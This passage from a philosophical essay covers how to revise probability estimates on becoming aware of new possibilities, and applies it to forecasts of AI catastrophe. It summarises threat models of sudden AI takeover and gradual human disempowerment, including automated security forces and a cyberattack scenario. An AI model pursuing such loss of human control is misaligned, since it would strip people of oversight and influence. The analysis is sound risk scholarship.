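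BOB and TENANT had equal credences, so the ratio rule requires them to stay equal. But if OTHER is true, the singer is a tenant and not Bob, so BOB and TENANT can be equal only if OTHER gets 0. Limiting the rule to mutually exclusive propositions gives the same result. LANDLORD and TENANT are mutually exclusive and cover every case, so each must stay at 0.5. LANDLORD and BOB are also mutually exclusive, so BOB must stay at 0.5 too, which leaves 0 for OTHER.

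Steele and Stefánsson's irrelevance condition appears to solve the problem. OTHER excludes both LANDLORD and BOB, so their probabilities must stay equal. It doesn't exclude TENANT, so TENANT's probability can change relative to theirs. If OTHER gets 0.2, then LANDLORD and BOB get 0.4 each.

| | LANDLORD | BOB | OTHER | TENANT (BOB or OTHER) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5 | 0.5 | not considered | 0.5 |
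| After, all ratios kept | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After, irrelevance condition applied | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The last row looks right. If the flat may have two tenants instead of one, it makes sense to become more confident that a tenant is singing.

In The Other Tails, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You give HEADS and TAILS a probability of 0.5 each. You think the tails side always shows a lion, so you also give 0.5 to LION, the claim that the coin will land with a lion face-up. Then you become aware that some ten-pence coins have Stonehenge on the tails side.

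| | HEADS | LION | STONEHENGE | TAILS (LION or STONEHENGE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5 | 0.5 | not considered | 0.5 |
| After, all ratios kept | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After, irrelevance condition applied | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| What a sensible person would do | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The first three rows are the same as in the flat except for their labels, but the third is now absurd. An engraving on a fair coin shouldn't make anyone think it more likely to land tails. The credence for STONEHENGE should come from LION alone.

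Mahtani can find no formal restriction on the rule that gets both cases right, since they have the same form but need different answers. She also thinks such cases are extremely common, because people often know of one way something could happen and later discover others. Steele and Stefánsson's framework treats a mixture of expansion and refinement as two successive steps, but here only one thing occurs to you. It is a refinement if you think of the flat's occupants as a landlord and a tenant, and an expansion if you think of them as a landlord and Bob.

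Mahtani used the coin example against an early draft of Steele and Stefánsson's condition, and they added the rigidity requirement in response. Your credence in LION, given that the coin lands on either HEADS or LION, should now be 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, but Awareness Rigidity would keep it at 0.5. They accept the coin as a counterexample to Awareness Rigidity. The amended condition no longer gives a wrong answer about the coin, but it can't help someone who doesn't yet know whether her case is like the coin or like the flat, because she would need to know whether rigidity holds before she could use the condition.

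Yet people easily tell the two cases apart. They differ in which credence rests on which. Your 0.5 for LION rests on your 0.5 for TAILS, which you hold because the coin is fair. In the flat, your 0.5 for TENANT rests on your 0.5 for BOB. Changing the background information can turn one case into the other. Suppose Bob has told you that the landlord has the shower on odd dates and the tenants have it on even ones, and you have lost track of the date. Your 0.5 for TENANT now rests on the rota, so learning of a second tenant should lower only your credence in BOB. Or suppose that, instead of tossing the coin, someone draws a card from a bag containing one card for each design found on ten-pence coins. If you thought there were two designs and then learn of a third, also for tails, your credence that the card shows a tails design should rise from 1/2 to 2/3.

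Pettigrew gives a case similar to the bag of cards. You don't know how common different political views are, so you give credence 1/3 each to your friend Jan being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative. Then you learn that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals, and you give each of the four positions 1/4. Your credence that Jan is a liberal has risen from 1/3 to 1/2, which violates the ratio rule, since formally you have only divided one option into two. Pettigrew thinks this is reasonable because these are the credences you would have had if you had known of all four positions from the start. One might object that ordoliberals are a subcategory and shouldn't count as much as centrists. He answers that, at least in politics, which positions count as main categories depends partly on political manoeuvring and doesn't indicate how many people hold them.

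Giving every outcome equal probability makes sense for a forecaster with no other information, but the result depends heavily on how finely she divides the outcomes. If she counted S, M, N and G equally, she would put 1/2 on losing control to AI by one route or the other. If she then split gradual disempowerment into its economic, cultural and political forms and counted each as a separate outcome, she would put 2/3 on losing control. The forecaster with 0.20, 0.05 and 0.75 clearly didn't get her probabilities by counting outcomes.

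### Takeover as Bob or as the lion

No one in this debate, including Mahtani, was writing about AI, but gradual disempowerment fits her pattern closely. It fits as long as the forecaster had a broad category in mind, loss of control to AI, and sudden takeover was the only form of it they knew.

| Role in the case | Flat | Coin | AI outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad category | TENANT | TAILS | Loss of control to AI |
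| Only form known before | BOB | LION | Sudden takeover (S) |
| Rival | LANDLORD | HEADS | No AI catastrophe (N) |
| Newly noticed form | OTHER | STONEHENGE | Gradual disempowerment (G) |

(Human misuse, M, has no counterpart in Mahtani's cases. It sits alongside N as another outcome in which AI itself does not end up in control.)

Before 2025 she would have given both "loss of control to AI" and "sudden takeover" a credence of 0.20. If she keeps every ratio between her credences, those two must stay equal, and her credence in G must be 0. To raise it to 0.10, she has to change the ratio of one of the two to N.

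If takeover is like Bob, she keeps the ratios among S, M and N the same, so all three shrink proportionally and S ends up at 0.18. Her probability of loss of control rises from 0.20 to 0.28 because she has found a second way it could happen, just as you found a second person who might be singing.

If takeover is like the lion, she keeps the ratios among loss of control, M and N fixed. These three cover all the possibilities, so their credences cannot change. G's credence has to come out of the 0.20 for loss of control, which is targeted transfer and leaves S at 0.10.

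Both readings start from the same credences and list of outcomes, and each correctly applies the ratio rule to a different set of propositions. The formal structure favours neither. If she can't decide and gives them equal weight, she ends up with 0.14 for sudden takeover, 0.24 for loss of control and a total risk of 0.2875.

The coin also helps explain why the forecaster's credence in sudden takeover falls to 0.11 if she later rules out G, a result that seemed to count against targeted transfer. If someone tells you after the toss that Stonehenge is not showing, your credence in LION becomes 0.375, and the rest goes to HEADS. That is correct, because Stonehenge could show only if the coin landed tails, so learning that it isn't showing is evidence for heads. But if you inspect the coin before the toss and find a lion on the tails side, your credence in LION goes back up to 0.5.

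The forecaster should make the same distinction. Suppose she thinks it 80 percent likely that the gradual path is open. If it is, she splits her 0.20 for loss of control into 0.125 for G and 0.075 for S. If it isn't, she assigns the whole 0.20 to S. The weighted average is 0.10 each, as in targeted transfer. If she learns that gradual disempowerment *does not happen*, her probability of sudden takeover rises to 0.11. If she learns that it *could not have happened*, that probability returns to 0.20, because AI would then have only one way of getting control. So on the coin reading, refuting the new scenario would leave her as worried about takeover as she was before she heard of it.

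### Attitudes held before the discovery

Mahtani thinks the trouble comes from describing the person in too little detail. In the standard picture, you have no attitude towards a possibility you haven't thought of. But people believe things while asleep, and know answers to quiz questions that they can't recall until someone gives them a clue. They may also have attitudes to possibilities that have never occurred to them, and these attitudes show up in how they would react.

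Her evidence is a variation on the flat. You run the kitchen tap, which interferes with the shower, and the singer shouts at the landlord to sort out the water, adding that he and Bob are tenants and have rights. This would only mildly surprise you if it were your first visit and the place looked like communal accommodation. It would astonish you if you had stayed many times in a cosy flat with two close friends who share all their news with you. In both versions, you had never thought about another tenant. If you had no attitude towards him in either, nothing in your state of mind explains why you react so differently.

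If these hidden attitudes are credences, ordinary conditionalization can explain much of the change in the ratios. Something in the tone of the singing might make you think of another tenant and also make it more likely that a tenant is singing. Finding a different coin with Stonehenge on it makes you think of STONEHENGE, but it isn't evidence that the next toss will land tails. The ratios change differently in the two cases because your earlier credences, including the hidden ones, were different.

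For the forecaster, the choice of method therefore depends on what her past credences covered. Her stated credences added up to 1, so any hidden credence in G must have been included in them. Perhaps her 0.20 covered every way of losing control, even though takeover was the only example she could have given. Or perhaps all three numbers were a little too high because she had divided among them some credence that belonged to none. Mahtani's test would be to imagine telling her in 2024 that people had lost their influence without any AI seizing power, and to ask whether she would have been astonished. The answer gives some idea of how much credence she had in G, but less idea of which stated credences included it. The test is also hard to run now that she has heard of gradual disempowerment, because it may seem to her that she always half expected it.

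Mahtani says she is only gesturing at an explanation. She sets aside cases involving radically new concepts, but that exception hardly applies to gradual disempowerment, which consists of familiar things such as jobs, taxes and elections. She also admits that a person's credence can shift merely because a possibility comes to mind, as when someone in therapy becomes conscious of a deep belief and then dismisses it. No rule about evidence explains such shifts, which she regards as a general problem for Bayesians.

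Roussos responds to the same two cases by keeping the ratio rule but applying it in the second of two stages. In the first stage, awareness revision, a person settles how the propositions on her new list correspond to those on her old one. In the second, she extends her beliefs using a reformulated ratio rule that starts from those correspondences and can handle cases like Mahtani's. The forecaster would first decide whether her old entry for takeover corresponds to "sudden takeover" or "loss of control to AI" on the new list. The rule would then give her proportional shrinkage if she chose "sudden takeover" and targeted transfer if she chose "loss of control to AI".

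Roussos's formal model lets people make these identifications however they choose. He proposes that they make them conservatively, keeping any earlier reasoning about the structure of their possibilities that the discovery doesn't affect, and he works this out for a special case. The advice seems sound for the coin, since learning about Stonehenge doesn't affect the reasoning that gave tails a probability of one half. It is less help to a forecaster who never wrote her reasoning down, or who picked 0.20 because it felt right and so has no earlier reasoning to preserve.

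### Awareness that arrives with an argument

People often become aware of a possibility and receive evidence about it at the same time. Piermont models this with what he calls *extended Bayesianism*. In his example, a patient thinks he has disease A, B or C, with credences of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. His doctor tells him that, according to new research, C comes in two variants, and his test results rule out the second. He can't conditionalize on this in the usual way, because he had no credence in the second variant.

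Piermont's patient first extends his credences to the new distinction, for instance by giving 1/8 to each variant of C and leaving A and B alone. Then he conditionalizes on what the doctor told him. He removes the 1/8 for the second variant and rescales the rest, which gives 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C. A is still twice as likely as B, because the news did not rule out any part of either. A was also twice as likely as C and is now four times as likely. In this model, ratios change only when the evidence contradicts part of an old possibility, and an old possibility that the evidence leaves intact never becomes less likely relative to another. If there is no evidence, the second step does nothing and the result is reverse Bayesianism. For a discovery outside the old list, Piermont applies the model to the person's credences given that something on the old list is true.

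This describes the forecaster's reading better than growth in awareness alone does, but it constrains her very little. Suppose the literature on gradual disempowerment convinces her that AI will be able to replace people in nearly all the work that now gives them influence. This claim could be true or false in futures that end in takeover, in misuse or in no catastrophe, so it splits each of her old outcomes in two. Piermont compares learning something of this kind to a paradigm shift, and his model then permits any new credences, except that an outcome with a credence of 0 must stay at 0. If, to use invented percentages, she thinks the claim holds in 90 percent of the futures with a takeover, 60 percent of those with misuse and 40 percent of those with no catastrophe, her credence in takeover, conditional on the old list of outcomes, rises from 0.20 to 0.35. If she thinks it holds equally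 often in all three, her credences in them don't change. Piermont considers this permissiveness a virtue because the evidence is unrelated to anything she had envisaged before.

A defender of the ratio rule could similarly split the surprise party case into two steps. First you become aware of the party, which leaves your ratios unchanged, and then you separately learn something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson call this defence artificial and ad hoc. Nothing else happens to you, so the second step would be an odd, spontaneous piece of learning that is hard to rationalize. They seem to be right about the party, because as soon as you think of it as a reason for the visit, you see that it would explain the visit. Mahtani also objects that if the new possibility gets probability 0 in the first step, no amount of conditionalizing in the second can raise it.

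The charge has much less force against gradual disempowerment, because the idea can be learned before the arguments for it. Kulveit and colleagues published the two together, but a reader can understand the idea that people might lose influence step by step before reading why a state funded by AI profits would neglect its citizens. Someone who meets the idea in a headline may have nothing else to go on for months. When she does read the arguments, she can say when the second step happened and what changed her mind. Mahtani's objection about starting at 0 does not apply either, provided she gave the idea some small credence when she first heard it.

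It is still difficult to call the second step learning, because much of the case for gradual disempowerment relies on facts the forecaster already knew, such as that firms prefer cheaper labour and that governments need tax revenue. She is like the cinema-goer, who already knew the owner. Mahtani mentions a philosopher who has been considering three propositions for some time, suddenly sees how they are related, and changes her credences without any new evidence or growth in awareness. Such cases are already awkward for Bayesians, so a two-step account of the forecaster replaces one gap in the theory with a better-known one.

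Separating the steps shows how the arguments would have to affect the old outcomes to justify each method. Suppose that she gives G only 0.01 when she first hears of it and reduces the old outcomes proportionally, so that S is at 0.198 and N at 0.7425. She then reads the arguments, and G rises to 0.10. If the arguments do not favour any of the old outcomes over the others, S ends up at 0.18 and N at 0.675, the same as if she had used proportional shrinkage in one step. To match targeted transfer, with S at 0.10 and N at 0.75, the arguments would have to halve the odds of takeover (S) relative to no catastrophe (N).

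Evidence about the coin can count against one outcome without counting against another. If you find a Stonehenge coin in your change, you become more confident that the coin about to be tossed also has Stonehenge on its tails side. A coin with that design can't land with a lion face-up, but it is just as likely to land heads, so your find lowers the probability of LION and not of HEADS. The forecaster would need to ask of each argument for gradual disempowerment whether it makes losing control to AI more likely or only describes another way it could happen.

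## Whether the old list of outcomes was already complete

The forecaster's credences of 0.20, 0.05 and 0.75 added up to 1 before she had heard of gradual disempowerment (G). Either one of her three outcomes already covered G without her noticing, or she was wrong to treat her list as complete. Mahtani's example of the flat and the coin raised this problem for sudden takeover (S). The problem also affects the forecaster's 0.75 for no AI catastrophe (N), where it is easier to miss because N is the only outcome she defined by what it excludes.

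Philosophers of science have argued since the 1960s about a similar problem involving the *catch-all*, the proposition that none of the listed possibilities is true.

### Making room with "none of the above"

In remarks from 1962, reprinted on the website Error Statistics in 2015 as *The “catch-all” factor*, the statistician G.A. Barnard pointed out that probabilities add up to 1 only if they cover every possibility. He didn't believe anyone could ever list all the hypotheses that might explain a set of data.

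One remedy for an incomplete list is to add "something else" and give it some of the probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* give the example of doctors who discover a new disease that could be causing their patients' symptoms. The new disease gets its probability from this catch-all, which covered every unlisted cause, and the probabilities of the known diseases stay the same.

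The philosopher Abner Shimony introduced the catch-all into the theory of scientific inference in 1970. In 1992, John Earman described new theories as "shaven off" from it, so that the catch-all holds probability for theories nobody has thought of yet. He was not satisfied with this, because each new theory gets only part of the probability that earlier ones left. If the catch-all starts at 0.20 and each new theory takes half of what remains, the fifth starts at about 0.006, however good it is.

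It is also unclear how large the catch-all should be at the start. Shimony thought that nobody should put a number on it. He preferred to give each investigation its own "local" set of possibilities, whose probabilities add up to 1. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn formalized this idea in 2016. In one version of their theory, they give the catch-all an unspecified credence τ between 0 and 1 and multiply the credence of every listed hypothesis by 1 − τ. In the other, they omit the catch-all, and every credence is conditional on the truth being on the list. Either way, one can still compare the listed hypotheses, because 1 − τ cancels out of their ratios. Those ratios stay the same when a new hypothesis comes out of the catch-all.

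Their example is a food inspector who believes that a careful kitchen infects 1 percent of its dishes with salmonella and a careless one 20 percent. She orders five dishes and all five test positive. The chance of that is 1 in 10 billion if the kitchen is careful and about 3 in 10,000 if it is careless, so if these are the only two hypotheses, the kitchen is almost certainly careless. But the result was improbable on both, so she wonders whether her test strips were contaminated, which would have made five positives certain. If she gives all three hypotheses the same initial probability, contaminated strips are now 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. A careless kitchen is still over three million times as probable as a careful one, as it was before she thought of the strips.

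The inspector had to explain a surprising result, which gave her a reason to look beyond her list and a way to judge what she found. The forecaster has no such result, so the proposal gives her only the ratios.

Leaving τ open also has drawbacks. All the inspector's beliefs become conditional on her list, which Wenmackers and Romeijn accept in order to keep an open mind. Ordinary Bayesians are guaranteed that their credences will converge on the true hypothesis. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded bayesianism* (2022) shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's proposal does not preserve this guarantee, though a modified version preserves a form of it. In his master's thesis, *A-ha, I hadn’t thought of that* (2022), Romanovskiy still prefers their proposal to its rivals for anyone who wants a catch-all, but he finds that the arguments for always including one fail.

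### Whether anyone can believe in "something else"

Steele and Stefánsson doubt that the catch-all makes sense to the forecaster who is supposed to believe in it. To understand "something else", she would need some idea of the full set of possibilities so that she could subtract the ones on her list. By assumption she can't articulate some of them, so it is hard to see what she would subtract from. This is why their theory needs expansion as well as refinement.

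They consider a compromise in which someone who knows more than the forecaster adds the catch-all to her list for her and gives it a credence of 0. They reject this because they want to describe her own limited view. They also concede that their doubts may rule out too much, since people have credences in many things they couldn't spell out. They still deny that rationality *requires* a catch-all, though their book allows one for a person who suspects that she has left something out.

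De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (2024), thinks the case against catch-alls depends on a bad inference. Critics argue that because we don't know the content of a catch-all, we can't tell how it relates to our evidence, and so we have no sensible way to give it a credence. De Canson's example is a person who has received a wrapped book. He thinks it might be a novel or a collection of poems, and he has never heard of short stories. If he knows that the friend who gave it loves experimental literature, he has good reason to think it is something else, precisely because he has no name for what it would be. Likewise, a physicist who has read Poincaré on how quickly theories go out of fashion may be confident that nobody has yet formulated the right one.

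Ordinary possibilities can be as hard to understand as a catch-all. De Canson imagines a physicist telling her that the candidates for a fundamental theory are supersymmetry and quantum gravity, and that there may be others. Without training in physics, she understands the two named theories no better than "something else". She also finds no precise way to say what makes a catch-all harder to understand than other propositions. Being able to give an example doesn't distinguish them, because the person with the wrapped book can easily give an example of the catch-all, such as the nearest book that is neither a novel nor a book of poems.

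These replies seem to answer the claim that a catch-all can never have a credence, but they don't make it easy to choose one. Knowing that a friend likes experimental fiction is good evidence about a wrapped book, but it is hard to think of equally good evidence about unnamed AI catastrophes.

### Awareness growth as refinement

De Canson also argues that the catch-all was on the list all along. Anyone who has credences in "novel" and "poems" and obeys the probability axioms must also have a credence in "neither". On the orthodox Bayesian view, logic or metaphysics fixes the complete set of possibilities, which does not grow when someone learns a new word. So unless "novel" and "poems" are the only possibilities, "neither" is also a possibility, whether or not the person has ever thought about it. She notes that this is ordinary. Anyone who thinks it might rain must also consider that it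 might not, and nobody finds "no rain" mysterious, since it could just as well be called "dry".

When the person with the book learns about short stories, the catch-all "neither" splits into "short stories" and "something else still", while "novel" and "poems" are unaffected. This is refinement, as when he learns that poems can be in prose or in verse. De Canson therefore holds that all awareness growth is refinement, and that it seems like expansion because the catch-all was left out of the list.

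Her paper is about how to describe awareness growth and gives no rule for setting the new credences. Bradley's version of reverse Bayesianism has a rule for refinements, which is to leave each old credence unchanged. Suppose the person gave 0.5 to a novel, 0.3 to poems and 0.2 to neither. He might now split the 0.2 into 0.15 for short stories and 0.05 for anything else, but the novel stays at 0.5 and poems at 0.3. Steele and Stefánsson's example of the film in an easy language is still an objection to Bradley's rule, though it doesn't affect de Canson's description.

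De Canson's view has an obvious difficulty with someone who is convinced that every book is either a novel or a collection of poems, because he has no "neither" to split. She answers that he has made a logical mistake by taking something to be necessary that isn't. He has never considered "neither", so he assigns it no credence, not even 0. Orthodox Bayesianism already demands that people recognize every necessary truth, which real people can't do. She concludes that awareness growth poses no additional problem, and that anyone troubled by this case should work on the old problem. This is a fair defence of orthodoxy, but it doesn't tell the mistaken person which of his credences to lower.

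*On Algebra Relativisation* (2024), de Canson's short reply to Steele and Stefánsson, gives a reason to think such people are rare. If the only film genres you can name are thrillers and comedies, and your possibilities are limited to what you can name, you should have a credence of 1 in "thriller or comedy" and be willing to bet your life on it. Hardly anyone would take that bet, because being unable to name another genre is no reason to think there isn't one. De Canson allows that the possibilities may depend on the person, as long as they include everything the person takes to be possible, named or not.

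In 2024, the forecaster surely would not have bet her life that the future would bring an AI takeover, human misuse of AI or a happy outcome in which people remain in charge. So if these were her three outcomes, she thought a fourth was possible, and her stated probabilities, which added up to 1, were slightly wrong or depended on an unstated assumption.

### What "no AI catastrophe" meant

"No AI catastrophe" could be a plain negation, like "no rain", that covers every outcome except takeover and misuse. It could also describe a particular kind of future, one in which things go well. The two readings were equivalent to her as long as she knew of no third way for AI to go badly, so we can't tell from her 0.75 which one she meant.

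Suppose that by N she meant "neither takeover nor misuse". Then N was the catch-all and included gradual disempowerment from the start. Refinement leaves takeover (S) and misuse (M) unchanged and takes the whole 0.10 from N, like the third option in the earlier table of revisions. She hasn't changed her credence in anything she had considered, since she still gives 0.75 to "neither takeover nor misuse". But her total risk rises from 0.25 to 0.35, because she now counts gradual disempowerment as a catastrophe, when she previously counted it among the good outcomes.

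Suppose instead that she meant "humans stay in control and fare well". Gradual disempowerment doesn't fit that outcome, takeover, or misuse, so her list was incomplete. If she adds it and keeps the ratios between her old probabilities the same, they all shrink by the same proportion.

De Canson would describe the same change without any expansion, and Wenmackers and Romeijn's conditional credences show how the two descriptions are compatible. Suppose the forecaster had already reserved 0.28 for outcomes she couldn't name. Her credences in S, M and N were then 0.144, 0.036 and 0.54, and the 0.20, 0.05 and 0.75 she quoted were conditional on one of the three happening. She now moves 0.08 from the reserve to G and leaves her other credences unchanged. To condition on her new list, she divides by 0.80 instead of 0.72, and gets the same figures as under proportional shrinkage, which are 0.18,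 0.045 and 0.675, with 0.10 for G. Any initial reserve of 0.10 or more can give these four numbers if she moves a suitable amount to G.

The reserve does affect what she can say about total risk. Before she heard of G, her named catastrophes came to 0.18, and some unknown part of the 0.28 in reserve was also bad, so the total was between 18 and 46 percent. Learning of G raised the lower bound to 26 percent and left the upper bound unchanged. If she follows Wenmackers and Romeijn and puts no number on the reserve, she can't give a range. She can say only that the risk is 32.5 percent if her list is complete, which is not what most people mean by p(doom).

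A third possibility is that she started with a 25 percent chance of AI catastrophe by any route, and only then divided it between the two routes she knew. "AI catastrophe" and "no AI catastrophe" cover everything, so refinement keeps them at 0.25 and 0.75, and G has to fit inside the 0.25. The principle doesn't determine how S and M share the loss. If G gets 0.10 and they shrink in proportion, S ends up at 0.12 and M at 0.03. If her broad category was only "loss of control to AI", the result is targeted transfer, as in the case where takeover was like the lion on the coin.

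| What she had in mind | S | M | N | G | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N was "neither takeover nor misuse" | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| N was "humans stay in control and fare well" | 0.18 | 0.045 | 0.675 | 0.10 | 0.325 |
| The 0.25 was "AI catastrophe", however caused | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| The 0.20 was "loss of control to AI" | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

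(In the first row, N after the change is what remains of the old N once G is out of it.)

She follows Bradley's version of the ratio rule in every row. The rule allows the new probability to come from N, from every existing outcome, or from the other catastrophes. Two forecasters could therefore have published the same three numbers in 2024, both followed the rule, and now disagree by ten percentage points about the total risk without either having made a mistake.

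How she arrived at her numbers is some guide to what they meant. If she estimated takeover and misuse separately, perhaps by multiplying the chances of the steps leading to each, and gave N the remaining 0.75, the first row fits. If she started with a hunch about whether AI would turn out badly, the third row fits better.

One could also imagine offering her two tickets in 2024. The first pays £100 if there is neither a takeover nor misuse, and the second pays £100 if humans stay in control and fare well. Had she valued the first at £75 and the second at £68, she would already have been giving a probability of 0.07 to other kinds of bad future. But she might well have valued both at £75, since she knew of no way for one to pay without the other. G would make the first ticket pay and the second worthless, so she can't keep both at £75. Asking which one she meant doesn't help, because she meant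 both. She is left with little more than Pettigrew's question of what she would have believed had she known of G from the outset.

### A list with "other AI catastrophe" on it

She would have avoided some of this trouble if her old list had included an entry for catastrophes she couldn't name, as some surveys invite respondents to do. Suppose the list gave "other AI catastrophe" (O) 0.05, S 0.20, M 0.05 and N 0.70. Gradual disempowerment (G) belongs in O. If she gives G 0.03, O splits into 0.03 for G and 0.02 for anything else, and the other probabilities don't change. Her total risk stays at 0.30, so anyone who heard that figure in 2024 doesn't need a new one.

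The arrangement works only while G's credence, g, is small. G is one kind of other AI catastrophe, so g can't exceed O's credence of 0.05. If g were 0.05, no probability would be left for any further route, and someone who has just found one gap in her list shouldn't be certain that there are no more. An explicit "other" therefore limits g, which reverse Bayesianism would leave to her judgement.

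If she still thinks G deserves 0.10, she has to say that her 0.05 for O was too low. This is a change of mind about a proposition she had already considered, so conservatism about awareness growth no longer covers it. A standard rule does exist for learning that something is more probable than you thought, from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. She raises O to its new value and rescales everything outside it in proportion. To leave 0.02 for further routes, she would raise O to 0.12, which gives these figures after rounding:

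| | Before | G at 0.03 | G at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover (S) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.185 |
| Human misuse (M) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.046 |
| No AI catastrophe (N) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.648 |
| Gradual disempowerment (G) | inside O | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Other AI catastrophe, without G | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Total risk | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.352 |

She needs to have learned something that justifies raising O from 0.05 to 0.12. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, whose model Steele and Stefánsson mention, base the probability of the catch-all on a person's past experience of limited awareness. On that approach, discovering that she had missed something as large as gradual disempowerment is evidence that she set O too low. But it is only one discovery, and she can't tell from it how much to raise O.

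The addition also need not come from the other outcomes in proportion. Jeffrey's rule assumes that whatever made her raise O doesn't change the relative probabilities of S, M and N. If she thinks that her old worry about takeover included some of what she now counts under G, she might take the 0.07 from S alone, leaving S at 0.13 and her total risk at 0.30. If she had been too quick to assume that a future without a takeover would be good, she might take it from N, and her total risk would be 0.37. The explicit entry has reduced the amount in dispute from 0.10 to 0.07.

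## Which outcomes the gradual path should draw its probability from

The forecaster's old numbers don't determine which outcomes the 0.10 for gradual disempowerment (G) should come from, and her memory of what she meant by them may not either. She can also look at how people would lose their influence and ask how she would have classified such a future in 2024. Depending on the details, she could have counted it as a sudden takeover (S), human misuse of AI (M) or no AI catastrophe (N).

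### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that economies, states and cultures now give people roughly what they want. People bring this about partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also serve people because they cannot run without them, and Kulveit and colleagues think this may matter more. Nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that didn't need people, so it is easy to overlook how much depends on that need.

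In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, and about 60 percent of GDP has gone to workers for over a century. Someone can buy a coffee because she earns money, and others grow, ship and serve it because they want to earn money too. Earlier machines took over tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. AI may eventually do that other work as well. Money would then stop going mainly to workers, and firms would have less reason to make what workers want. Firms that insist on human approval for every decision would lose business to firms that don't. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes it more likely that AI will take them.

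States have needed people as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI with today's *rentier states*, which are funded by oil or other outside revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. Even a dictator needs police officers and soldiers, who may refuse an order, and he has to fear an uprising. An automated security force would remove the risk of refusal, and good enough surveillance could prevent an uprising by stopping protests before they start.

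The argument about culture is similar. Ideologies have spread through people, so one that destroyed its believers tended to disappear with them. Once AI systems also write, recommend and pass on ideas, an ideology could keep spreading even if it left no human believers alive.

When one of these systems fails people, the others may not correct it. Kulveit and colleagues think that taxing AI companies and sharing out the money would only shift the burden of protecting people from the economy to the state. People who live on state payments no longer fund the state, and the state gains power over them just when it has less reason to listen to them. A failing system can also make the others worse. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape laws and public opinion, and companies that get rich by replacing people will have the means and the motive to do the same.

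People could lose their influence even if every AI system did what its operators asked. The pressure could come from companies that want profits, states that want to keep up with their rivals, and people who want others to stop looking down on relationships with AI.

The process could also look like success for a long time. In what Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever, with less crime, better public services and a growing GDP, while their share of influence shrinks. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI activity makes land, energy and raw materials so expensive that people can't afford necessities, even though the economy as a whole is booming.

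The weakest part of the argument is the step from each mechanism to all of them together. The rentier states show that institutions can stop serving people they depend on less, and the tobacco companies show that institutions can profit from harming people. But people still ran these institutions, and some of them did very well. These cases are much better evidence that most people could lose their influence than that everyone could.

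### Risks that accumulate

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, had already described another slow route to catastrophe, which she calls *accumulative* risk. Many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse it can't recover from. She compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor, and contrasts it with *decisive* risk, in which an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system pursuing a destructive goal, ends humanity or its prospects.

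Her example is set in 2040. Deepfakes and targeted propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1 percent of people control over 70 percent of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack knocks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments are too distrusted and too busy at home to organize a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into wars. (She calls the scenario "the perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and trust, economic destabilization, and rights.)

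A single superintelligent system could affect every part of society at once, and nothing would stop it. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, many AI systems each damage one part of society, and the damage spreads along particular connections and builds up. She considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a disruption can spread quickly, but not that the world couldn't recover from one.

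*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* puts both kinds of slow catastrophe under "gradual loss of control", which it describes as unintentional, with many AI systems interacting in ways that nobody can trace to any one of them. Its historical parallel is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share indices lost almost $1 trillion in value and rebounded in less than half an hour. A large sell order had set off a chain of sales by high-speed trading algorithms, after a switch to automated trading that had taken years. This parallel fits Kasirzadeh's scenario better than Kulveit and colleagues', which may contain no crash. The rebound is a reason for some optimism about both.

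Kasirzadeh's catastrophe ends with a cyberattack and wars, so in 2024 the forecaster could easily have counted it as human misuse (M). The years before the attack bring manipulation, surveillance and lost jobs, which, as Kasirzadeh points out, people who worried about existential risk usually treated as a separate class of social or ethical problems. Geoffrey Hinton said that such concerns were not "existentially serious". A forecaster who agreed with him would have counted a future full of these problems, but without the attack, as no AI catastrophe.

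### Futures that used to count as good

Some published lists of outcomes are even simpler than the forecaster's. *AI Survival Stories* (2025), by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, examines an argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. It calls the futures in which humanity survives "survival stories". Vredenburgh's *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* draws on Kasirzadeh to argue that this model needs to be more complicated to cover accumulative risks. A world of well-fed people with no say in anything is hard to place on a list that contains only destruction and survival, though it would seem to count as survival as long as the people stay alive.

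The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, gives the clearest reason for taking G from N. He divides the future into two phases. In Phase 1, people have to align AI with what its users and developers want, and prevent catastrophic misuse. They lose if they fail, and otherwise enter Phase 2, where they have to keep control of a world in which AI is better than they are at nearly everything. He thinks gradual disempowerment happens by default in Phase 2. It doesn't require AI systems to disobey, revolt or work together against people.

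On this view, a slow catastrophe can happen only in futures that avoid a fast one. A simple timing model expresses this:

P+(G) = P(N) × P(G given no earlier catastrophe)

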